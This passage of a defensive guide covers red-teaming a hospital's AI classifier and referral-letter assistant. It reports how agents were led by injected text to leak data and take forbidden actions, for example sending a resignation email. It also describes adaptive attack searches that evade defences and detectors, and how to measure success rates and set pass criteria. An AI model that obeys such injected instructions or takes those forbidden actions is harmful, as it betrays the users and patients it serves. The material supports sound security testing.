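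Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The published overall success rate is 12.7%, probably because it counts user sessions and one session can include several attempts. Indirect injection did far better than direct injection:

| Harmful result | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
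| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These figures support giving indirect injection more of the hospital's tester-days. But the scenarios differed and participants chose where to spend their effort, so the figures don't show that an attack through a letter is five times as dangerous as one by a clerk.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. One attempt per target produced violations for 20 to 60% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models. This was a severe test, because every attack had already worked at least once. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, so switching to another model from its current supplier is unlikely to solve the hospital's problem.

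Stored attacks become much less informative once a developer has built a defence against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, and most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

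In the automated attacks, a program proposes some wording, scores the target's response and uses the best candidates to write the next round. Spotlighting, one of the defences, marks which parts of the prompt the model should trust. Stored attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with stored attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

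Detectors did little better. The search evaded three of the four tested, including PromptGuard, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Many successful attacks presented the harmful act as a routine step needed to finish the user's task, making them hard to distinguish from genuine office procedures. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

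The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power and, in some cases, the detector's confidence score. A real attacker writing to the hospital may have neither, so the results can't be used to predict how often a letter would succeed. They do show that a supplier's figure from tests on stored attacks is no evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

### People and automated tools

Two open-source tools can automate much of the repetitive work. Garak, a scanner which NVIDIA maintains, sends a model large sets of prepared attacks, called probes, and runs detectors on the replies to count failures. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is more of a toolkit that testers can use to connect to a target, rewrite prompts in other languages or encodings, hold a conversation over several turns and score the results.

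Garak suits a first pass over a model or a comparison between two suppliers. PyRIT takes more setting up but is easier to adapt to a whole product. Neither is built for the hospital's systems, so a tester has to write code that places each attack in a referral letter, starts a summary and checks the test mailboxes afterwards. Without that code, either one would test only the model's replies and could miss every harmful tool call.

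Microsoft's team learned to combine automated and manual testing, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues' review of more than 100 products. The team developed PyRIT to cover more risks than people could test by hand, but still relies on people to decide which risks matter, recognise harm in specialist fields such as medicine, and judge how a reply would affect someone. The review also describes a video-processing product with an outdated component that let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf. Testers who only sent prompts to the model would probably have missed this flaw.

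This is Microsoft's experience with its own products and its own tool, not a controlled comparison. Nasr and colleagues compare automated and human attacks more directly. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. But the humans came from a competition with more than 500 participants. The hospital will have perhaps two testers, so it can't assume they would find everything a crowd would.

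Automated tools can also exaggerate how much they have covered. Help Net Security reports a study in which researchers compared two of them, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken into | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining the model on those attacks | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

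PISmith found more attacks but produced the weaker defence. The researchers think this is at least partly because such tools keep rewording a trick that works, so thousands of successes may come from only a few methods. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. The hospital's report should therefore group successful attacks by method instead of giving only a total.

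A sensible plan for the 12 days of injection testing would be to run the tools early, mostly unattended, and have the testers do what the tools cannot. The testers could study which letters almost worked, combine tools in unexpected ways and write attacks that sound as if they came from the clinics the hospital deals with.

### What newer models have changed

The best models of late 2026 resist prompt injection far better than those in the 2025 competition. Several figures come from system cards, which developers publish to report on a model's behaviour and safety tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a baseline from late 2025, and VentureBeat covers the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers its successor from July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety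 Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
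| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 2.3% within 15 attempts |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 94.3% within 15 attempts |

The tests use different attacks, so the rows don't form a single trend. They do suggest that the leading models no longer fail almost every time, as agents did in 2025. Other models may still do so, since Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download, failed almost every time. A hospital that switched from a rented model to one on its own servers, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, could lose much of this improvement.

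Indirect injection still succeeds more often than direct injection. Attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For the later GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

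Low scores also depend on which attacks the test includes. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model trained to find attacks automatically and acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker recorded a 2.5% attack success rate against the same model, so the claim is wrong or out of date. PromptArmor's benchmark is still closer to the hospital's use than a chatbot test is, because it focuses on long office tasks.

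Nasr and colleagues' finding that adaptive attacks beat stored ones has held up better than their exact percentages. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. One researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

The results for Opus 4.6 are the most useful to the hospital because the same model went from 0% to 78.6% when its surroundings changed. A system card's tests are limited in the same way as a benchmark's, since they don't include the hospital's own letters and tools.

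### Can the weakness be removed?

David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also conceded there may never be a complete solution. Like NIST, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to plan for malicious output. They add that a model given untrusted input may reveal any private information in its prompt.

The progress of newer models partly counters this view. If attacks on a future model fail so often that criminals give up, the remaining weakness may matter little in practice. But an attacker can keep trying, and a model that resisted every attack in 129 scenarios could still fail in another. David C also bases his argument on how current models process text, so it might not apply to a model with a different structure.

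Developers can protect the hospital without settling the question by limiting what a deceived model can do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An outside clinic can't search the hospital's records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading the clinic's letter. This would be less convenient for the doctor, because finding an earlier scan mentioned in the letter would become a separate step.

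In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more flexible design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts particular items from it, such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each item came from and checks a policy before every tool call. Hidden text in a letter could still falsify the date, but it couldn't add a step that sends a message.

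These designs protect the text of the summary much less. The assistant has to read the letter to summarise it, so text in the letter can still cause it to leave something out. The hospital could display the classifier's result directly on the doctor's screen, where no letter can remove it, and link each statement in the summary to its source. The summary could still omit an earlier finding that appears only in the notes. David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the hospital might reasonably decide that doctors must read some kinds of letter in full.

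The limits on tools are easier to test than the model. Testers can replace the language model with a short program that makes the worst requests they can think of, such as opening another patient's record, sending notes to an unlisted address or hiding data in a permitted message. They then don't need to find wording that deceives the model. Any request that gets through is an ordinary software fault, which a developer can reproduce and correct because the program makes the same requests every time.

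## Measuring the results and setting a pass mark

A fault in the messaging tool is easy to judge, because a forbidden message either gets through or doesn't. Testers measure attacks on the models by their success rate, and the hospital has to decide whether that rate is low enough. The rate for the same product can vary widely depending on how the testers count.

### What to state beside a success rate

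An attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, means little unless the testers state the conditions behind it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mistakes in jailbreak research to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. In one study, the researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but they gave the rival one response per harmful request, while their own method drew 392 and kept the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

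Chouldechova and colleagues also showed how often repetition alone can produce a harmful answer. They sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that made its answers very random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

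The hospital's report should therefore give these conditions with every rate. The examples are invented.

| Condition | Example for referral letters | How it can change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set | 300 letters built on 12 methods | Weak or repetitive letters lower it |
| Attempts | One summary per letter, all counted | Counting the best of ten raises it |
| Attacker knowledge | Testers knew the instructions and the detector | Attacks designed for the defence raise it |
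| Model version | The supplier's version number and the test dates | An update can move it either way |
| Settings | Randomness, system prompt, filters, tool permissions | One changed filter can move it either way |
| Grader | A program searches the test mailboxes, and a doctor checks for omissions | False alarms raise it and missed successes lower it |

The attacks also have to aim at something harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" political requests from the earlier study, they found only one whose answer would clearly break the supplier's policy. A letter that makes the hospital's model write in bullet points shows that the model follows instructions in letters, but testers shouldn't count it with the letters that make the model remove a finding.

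There is no settled standard for reporting these results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-team testing.

### How many attempts are enough

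If the testers send 299 letters and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for 299 attempts it is about 1%. A higher true rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on the rate |
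|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts, so testers can't establish very low rates by hand.

An attacker can also repeat an attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that every letter has the same chance, which may be badly wrong. Suppose that one letter in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do:

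| Pattern | Average rate | Letters that work at least once in 100 tries | Letters that work every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% | Almost none |
| One letter in 100 always works | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the second pattern, an attacker who picks one letter at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends each of the 100 letters once is certain to succeed.

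The testers' own bound fails in the same way. If they had sent three letters about 100 times each, they would have missed the bad letter 97% of the time. To bound the average rate for letters of this kind, they should send 299 independently chosen letters, one per attempt.

Testers should therefore record results letter by letter. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for jailbreaks that counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. Reporting this measure beside the usual "at least once" figure helps distinguish letters that always work from those that work only occasionally.

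Real results usually fall between the two patterns. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and fit a curve, the beta distribution, to the spread of those chances. They then predict the share of requests that will break at least once in N attempts from the share that broke in a smaller number, n:

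share at N ≈ 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n/N)^α

Here α comes from the fitted curve, and a larger α means the share rises faster with more attempts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 29% of letters work at least once in 50 attempts and α is 0.1. The formula predicts that 44% will work at least once within 500 attempts. With the same curve, the average chance of success per attempt is only about 5%. If every letter had that 5% chance, 92% would have worked within 50 attempts.

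Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict an attack's success within 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A hospital that compares defences on single attempts could therefore choose the one that a persistent attacker would defeat sooner.

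### Comparing two releases

Suppose 12 of 400 attacks succeed against the current release and 28 of 400 against the new one. The rate has risen from 3% to 7%, or 4 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.07 × 0.93/400) ≈ 0.0153

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. The new release is probably worse, but the testers can't tell whether it is slightly worse or much worse.

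The interval is wider if the testers sent 40 letters ten times each, because attempts with the same letter tend to have the same result. If the correlation between those attempts is 0.5 (an invented figure), 400 attempts provide only as much information as about 73 independent ones. The interval then runs from about −3 to 11 points, and the apparent rise could be chance. Sending the same letters to both releases and comparing the results letter by letter usually narrows the interval.

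Whether to add letters or repeat the existing ones depends on what the hospital wants to know. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeats reduce the uncertainty about the 40 letters in the set. They reduce it much less for letters the testers haven't written, so a claim about those needs a larger set. NIST's work concerns correct answers rather than attacks, but the same reasoning applies.

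### Correcting an imperfect grader

When a second language model judges whether an attack succeeded, its mistakes change the rate. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failures that it correctly rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that dates from 1978:

true rate ≈ (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

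If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 marks 6% of attempts as successful, the corrected rate is 0.04/0.88, or about 4.5%. In 1,000 attempts, about 45 would be real successes. The grader would correctly mark 41 of these as successes and wrongly mark 19 of the 955 failures as successes, for a total of 60. Even with a specificity of 0.98, almost a third of the successes it marked would be false.

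People have to label a sample of attempts to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. At low attack rates, the correction depends heavily on specificity. If people label 100 failed attempts and the grader gets two wrong, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%. At 93%, the corrected rate would be below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

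The interval should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which concerns reviews of scientific papers, shows one way to do it. The researchers drew a new random sample of papers 10,000 times, varied the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval. The hospital could do the same with letters.

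A grader can also distort a comparison between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail in half of all cases, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are still 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the grader raises more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. If the hospital's new release produces differently worded summaries, the testers should recheck the grader on them.

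For a test of this size, it may be simpler to have a person read all 60 reported successes and remove the false ones, then read a random sample of the other attempts to estimate how many successes the grader missed.

### What the bounds leave out

All these calculations treat the attacks as a sample from a larger group. If 299 letters fail, the 1% bound applies to letters the testers could have drawn in the same way, but not to a method nobody on the team has thought of. Feng and colleagues similarly note that their curve's fitted values belong to the chosen set of requests and may change with a different set. The spotlighting defence resisted stored attacks far better than adaptive ones, so testing it with more stored attacks would have given a more precise success rate for those attacks but no estimate for adaptive ones, which were the relevant threat.

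Adaptive attempts don't fit the calculation either, because the testers use what they learn from each failure to choose the next attempt. Describing the testers' knowledge, their effort and what they achieved is more useful. One success proves that a weakness exists, even when nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate.

### From a rate to a severity

The hospital also needs to know which weakness to repair first. Conventional security teams often start with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, describes in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, how to adjust a base score for current threats and the organisation's own environment. The security vendor Rapid7 (2023) says the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to judge risk.

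CVSS works well for ordinary flaws in the software around a model. For example, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) mentions a flaw, scored at 9.6, in widely used software for connecting agents to tools. It let an attacker run code remotely. CVSS suited this flaw because it was in particular code and had clear consequences.

CVSS suits weaknesses in models less well. Base metrics describe qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments", according to a definition quoted in CYRISMA's *Understanding CVSS and What’s New in Version 4.0*. But a model's tendency to follow instructions in a letter may change with the supplier's next update, and the consequences depend on the tools that the hospital connects to it. CVSS also has no field for a success rate, so an attack that works 2% of the time can get the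 same score as one that works 90% of the time. A missed diagnosis is difficult to express too. The supplemental Safety metric doesn't affect the score, although a hospital can account for danger to patients through the environmental metrics.

OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, which adds the agent's abilities to the CVSS score. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. An assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, and then calculates:

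uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors/10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong, validated ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is therefore 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1. OWASP advises reducing the agent's autonomy or access in such cases, because repairing the technical flaw alone would leave most of the risk.

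This is useful advice for the hospital, but the scores have problems. OWASP's ten worked examples range from low to critical on CVSS alone. With the uplift and without any mitigation, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equal, so the scoring system would do little to help a team with those ten weaknesses decide where to start.

AIVSS also does not include a measured success rate. One of its factors is how much the agent's behaviour varies, so an unpredictable agent scores higher than a predictable one, even if the attack works every time on the predictable agent. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. Until then, the hospital can use the ten factors as a checklist and should report the severity score and the success rate separately. Neither system helps much with altered scans,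 where a doctor's judgement of the harm is probably the better guide.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

The hospital should set its acceptance criteria before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to call whatever it got acceptable. The draft European standard also has a clause on acceptance criteria. Each criterion should include the number of attempts and the counting rule. Otherwise, someone could turn a fail into a pass by counting only the first attempt instead of the best of ten.

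The hospital can set a pass mark based on the harm, the exposure and how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose an outside clinic could send 50 malicious letters before anyone noticed, and the hospital will accept at most a 5% chance that any of them leaks a record. If the attempts are independent, the highest acceptable leak rate per letter is 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%. Testers would need to try roughly 2,900 letters with no leaks to support a claim that the rate is that low, and the claim would still fail if an attacker found one letter that always worked.

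It is therefore better to apply the strictest criteria to conventional software, where testers can check every kind of forbidden request, and to accept a looser criterion for the model. These criteria for the hospital product are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify each number.

| Part | Harm, and the attacker's opportunity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A backdoor hides abnormalities; an insider could add a few hundred scans | With 250 planted scans, none of three trained models passes marked abnormal scans more than 2 points more often than a clean model |
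| Model | A copy helps an attacker prepare altered scans; a contractor could send 10,000 queries | Attacks from the copy carry over at most 5 points more often than attacks from a model trained on public labels |
| Inputs | A missed abnormality; a patient may need only one altered scan | Of 500 abnormal scans that the classifier flags, simple edits hide at most 10 and calculated changes at most 50 |
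| Outputs | Exposure of a patient's diagnosis; anyone with access to the scores could try | The attack finds at most 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
| Retrieval | A summary omits a finding; any clinic can send letters | At most 3 of 773 independently chosen letters remove a listed finding |
| Tools | A patient's notes leave the hospital; an attacker could try many letters | No forbidden search or message gets through when a program makes every request on an agreed list |
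| Hosting | Someone replaces the model file; stolen passwords are common | A stolen password alone never gives a tester permission to replace the file |

The retrieval criterion allows three successes because a rule allowing none often rejects good products. A product with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 letters without a success. Allowing three successes in 773 letters supports the same 1% bound and raises that chance to 46%, but the hospital has to make more than twice as many attempts.

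The criterion for inputs may be impossible to meet, because published defences resist calculated changes poorly. If so, the hospital shouldn't quietly raise the limit to match the result. It could require a radiologist to read every scan, including those the classifier passes, and set a new criterion for that use.

Adaptive attacks need a pass criterion that doesn't depend on a success rate. For example, two testers who know the defences could spend eight days trying to send a test patient's notes to an unapproved mailbox, and the assistant would fail if they succeeded once. The hospital also needs a criterion for ordinary work, because an assistant that rejects every letter would pass the injection tests. It could require the assistant to include every important finding in 98% of harmless test cases.

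Someone has to decide what happens when a product fails a criterion. OWASP recommends that a committee from security, privacy and engineering classify each agent's risk before release, and that high-risk agents get further approval. In the hospital, a senior doctor should take part in the decision, and a manager whose project is late should not be the one to accept a failed criterion. Whoever accepts it should record the weakness, the reason for using the product anyway and the date the acceptance expires.

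## Repairing, retesting and testing again over time

When the product fails a criterion, the hospital can change the model, add controls around it, withdraw a feature or accept the risk. The right choice depends on the cause. A developer can correct a fault in the messaging tool's code, but most repairs for prompt injection only make the attack rarer or less harmful.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | Example in the hospital product | Cost | What it leaves open |
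|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train the classifier on correctly labelled altered scans | Computing time, perhaps some accuracy, and a new model to test | Kinds of change missing from the training |
| Input filter | Hold back letters that a detector flags | Delayed referrals | Attacks reworded to pass the detector |
| Output filter | Show "normal" or "abnormal" without an exact score | Less information on borderline scans | Attacks that need only the label |
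| Narrower permissions | Let the assistant search only the open patient's record | Staff do wider searches by hand | Misuse of that patient's record |
| Human approval | A doctor confirms each outgoing message | Time and attention | Approval without reading |
| Rate limit | Cap the scans each account can submit in a day | Slower bulk work | Attacks that need few queries |
| Withdrawal | Remove the messaging tool | The whole benefit of the feature | Harm by other routes |

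Retraining is the only one of these that changes the model itself, and it can undo earlier work. MITRE warns that fine-tuning a language model can remove safe behaviour it had already learned. The hospital can retrain its classifier, but for the rented language model it has to wait for the supplier or rely on its own controls.

A rate limit would slow the contractor who wants to copy the classifier, but a patient who needs one altered scan would never reach the limit. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas and watching for people who spread requests over several accounts. It also notes that limits may not help once an attacker has an offline copy of the model.

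Approval works best when people rarely have to give it. MITRE suggests matching the amount of oversight to the consequences of the action, since every approval takes time. The hospital could skip approval for searches within the open record and require it for any message sent outside the hospital. The doctor should see the recipient and the exact text, because they can't check a message if the approval box shows only "Send message?"

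Withdrawal can be partial. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and other services. OpenAI first offered it to business customers in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. On its help page, quoted by Willison (2026) in *5th June 2026*, OpenAI explains that the setting blocks the last step of a data theft but doesn't keep injected text out of what the model reads. Injected text in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. Similarly, a letter could still distort a summary even if the hospital removed its messaging tool.

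Some risk will therefore remain after any repair the hospital can make. The hospital can reasonably accept that risk if the product meets its criteria and another control, such as a doctor who sees the classifier's result directly, would catch the harm in time. Otherwise it should stop using the product for that task. The record of the decision should include the measured success rate, the controls that the decision depends on, and the events that would reopen it, as well as the weakness, the reason and the expiry date. For example, the hospital has to decide again if someone removes the direct display of the classifier's result.

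### Retesting a repair

A finding is not closed when a developer reports that the repair is finished. In an entry on red teaming that it added to ATLAS in July 2026, MITRE advises organisations to give each finding an owner, track the repair, retest the system and turn confirmed failures into regression tests. For the hospital, a retest could have four steps:

1. Repeat the original attack under the original conditions, on both the old version and the repaired one.
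2. Try variants, including attacks by someone who knows what the repair does.
3. Check ordinary work, such as summaries of harmless letters.
4. Add the attack to the regression suite, the stored set of past attacks that the team reruns after each change.

The old version is a control. If the attack no longer works there either, something other than the repair has changed, perhaps the supplier's model, and the attack's failure on the new version is not evidence that the repair worked.

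One failed attempt after a repair isn't enough to show that the repair worked, either. Suppose the original letter succeeded in 15% of attempts (an invented figure). If the repair had no effect, 19 attempts in a row would all fail less than 5% of the time, so 19 failures suggest that the repair lowered the success rate. They don't show that it lowered the rate enough, because the same result is compatible with a success rate of 14%.

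At first, each variant should change only one thing, such as the wording, language, position in the letter or file format. If an attack fails in English but works in Polish, the repair probably blocks the English wording without removing the weakness. The check on ordinary work should include harmless letters that resemble attacks, such as one asking the hospital to disregard earlier correspondence, because a new filter is most likely to block those by mistake.

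Altered scans need different treatment in the regression suite because testers calculate them for one set of model parameters. Retraining changes those parameters, so a stored scan may no longer fool the new classifier even if another equally small change would. The suite should keep the original scan and the search settings, and testers should rerun the search on each new model.

### How a product can pass its own tests and stay weak

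Rerunning stored attacks shows whether an old fault has returned, but it is a poor measure of security once developers have used the same attacks to design their repairs. They may add the attackers' phrases to a filter or train a model on the attacks, and the product then resists those attacks but few others.

To detect this, the testers can keep some attacks from the developers. Suppose they have 12 attack methods, share letters based on eight of them and keep the other four secret. After the repair, they also write new letters using the eight shared methods. The results below are invented.

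| Letters | Success before the repair | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 letters the developers saw | 15% | 1% |
| 200 new letters using the same eight methods | 14% | 9% |
| 100 letters using the four secret methods | 16% | 15% |

Much of the repair's gain depended on the exact wording (second row), and other attack methods work about as well as before (third row). The first row alone would suggest that the repair had nearly solved the problem.

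The testers should hold back whole attack methods rather than a random selection of letters, because two letters based on the same trick may be almost identical. Once a developer has studied a held-out attack to make a repair, the testers should move it to the regression suite and replace it. Even without seeing the attacks, developers can tune the product to them if they get a score after every small change, so the hospital might use the held-out set only for major releases.

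### Google's continuous tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has repeatedly attacked successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024 to test them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme and a repair that did well against stored attacks but much worse against new ones.

In a typical scenario, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in a conversation and now asks Gemini to summarise an email. The email contains instructions to send the number to the attacker, who doesn't know it. An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working tool call that contains the right number, so writing out the call as text doesn't count. The team created 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario and split them so that it could develop an attack on some and score it on others.

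Three automated methods produced most of the attacks:

- In Actor-Critic, one model writes an injection, the target's probabilities show how close it came, and another model suggests improvements.
- Beam Search starts with a plain request and adds random pieces of text, keeping those that make the harmful call more likely.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only the target's output and measures how many edits would turn it into the harmful call.

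Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. The team then tried eight defences. In 16 of 24 combinations of defence and method, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it. The adapted attacks did worse in the other eight, probably because the defence gave the search poor feedback, much as obfuscated gradients do. A retest should therefore include the old attacks as well as attacks adapted to the defence.

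For Gemini 2.5, Google changed the model itself. The team used its successful attacks to generate many thousands more, then produced safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt. A separate check removed any response that still followed the attacker's instructions. Google fine-tuned the model on what remained and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

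| Tool and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the mean fall in percentage points. The effect varied widely. Training nearly eliminated attacks that relied on random text, but the best attack in ordinary language still worked almost every time on the calendar tool.

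Shi and colleagues had first tried 1,799 stored prompts that used five tools absent from the training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Holding out tools was not enough, because the team had developed these attacks against the older model. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests. Those tests were also limited, because they used the same three methods that had produced the training attacks.

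Adding a warning against revealing private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the rate on Gemini 2.0 had been 10.8%. Adding a warning takes little work, but Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call. It could also get in the way when a user wants to share private data, such as when a hospital answers a referral.

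The team cites Gemini's score on LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer, as evidence that training hadn't made the model less useful. Gemini matched other top models there, but a general ranking could easily miss a narrower problem, such as a model that ignores legitimate requests in letters. The later Gemini 4 Argon did much better on Gray Swan's tracker, as the earlier comparison of newer models shows. That tracker used different attacks, though, so the two sets of figures can't measure Google's progress since 2025.

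### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. It used reinforcement learning because many harmful tasks take dozens of steps and it is clear only at the end whether an attack succeeded.

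Before choosing an attack, the attacking model can try a draft in a simulator. The simulator returns everything the browser agent would do, along with the agent's reasoning, and the attacker revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to have an advantage over them.

In one attack the system found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. A test that checked only for forbidden phrases in the agent's answer would probably have missed it.

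OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found in testing, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also respond to attacks by changing its monitoring or the agent's instructions, and it feeds methods seen in real attacks into the same cycle. It reports that the automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports.

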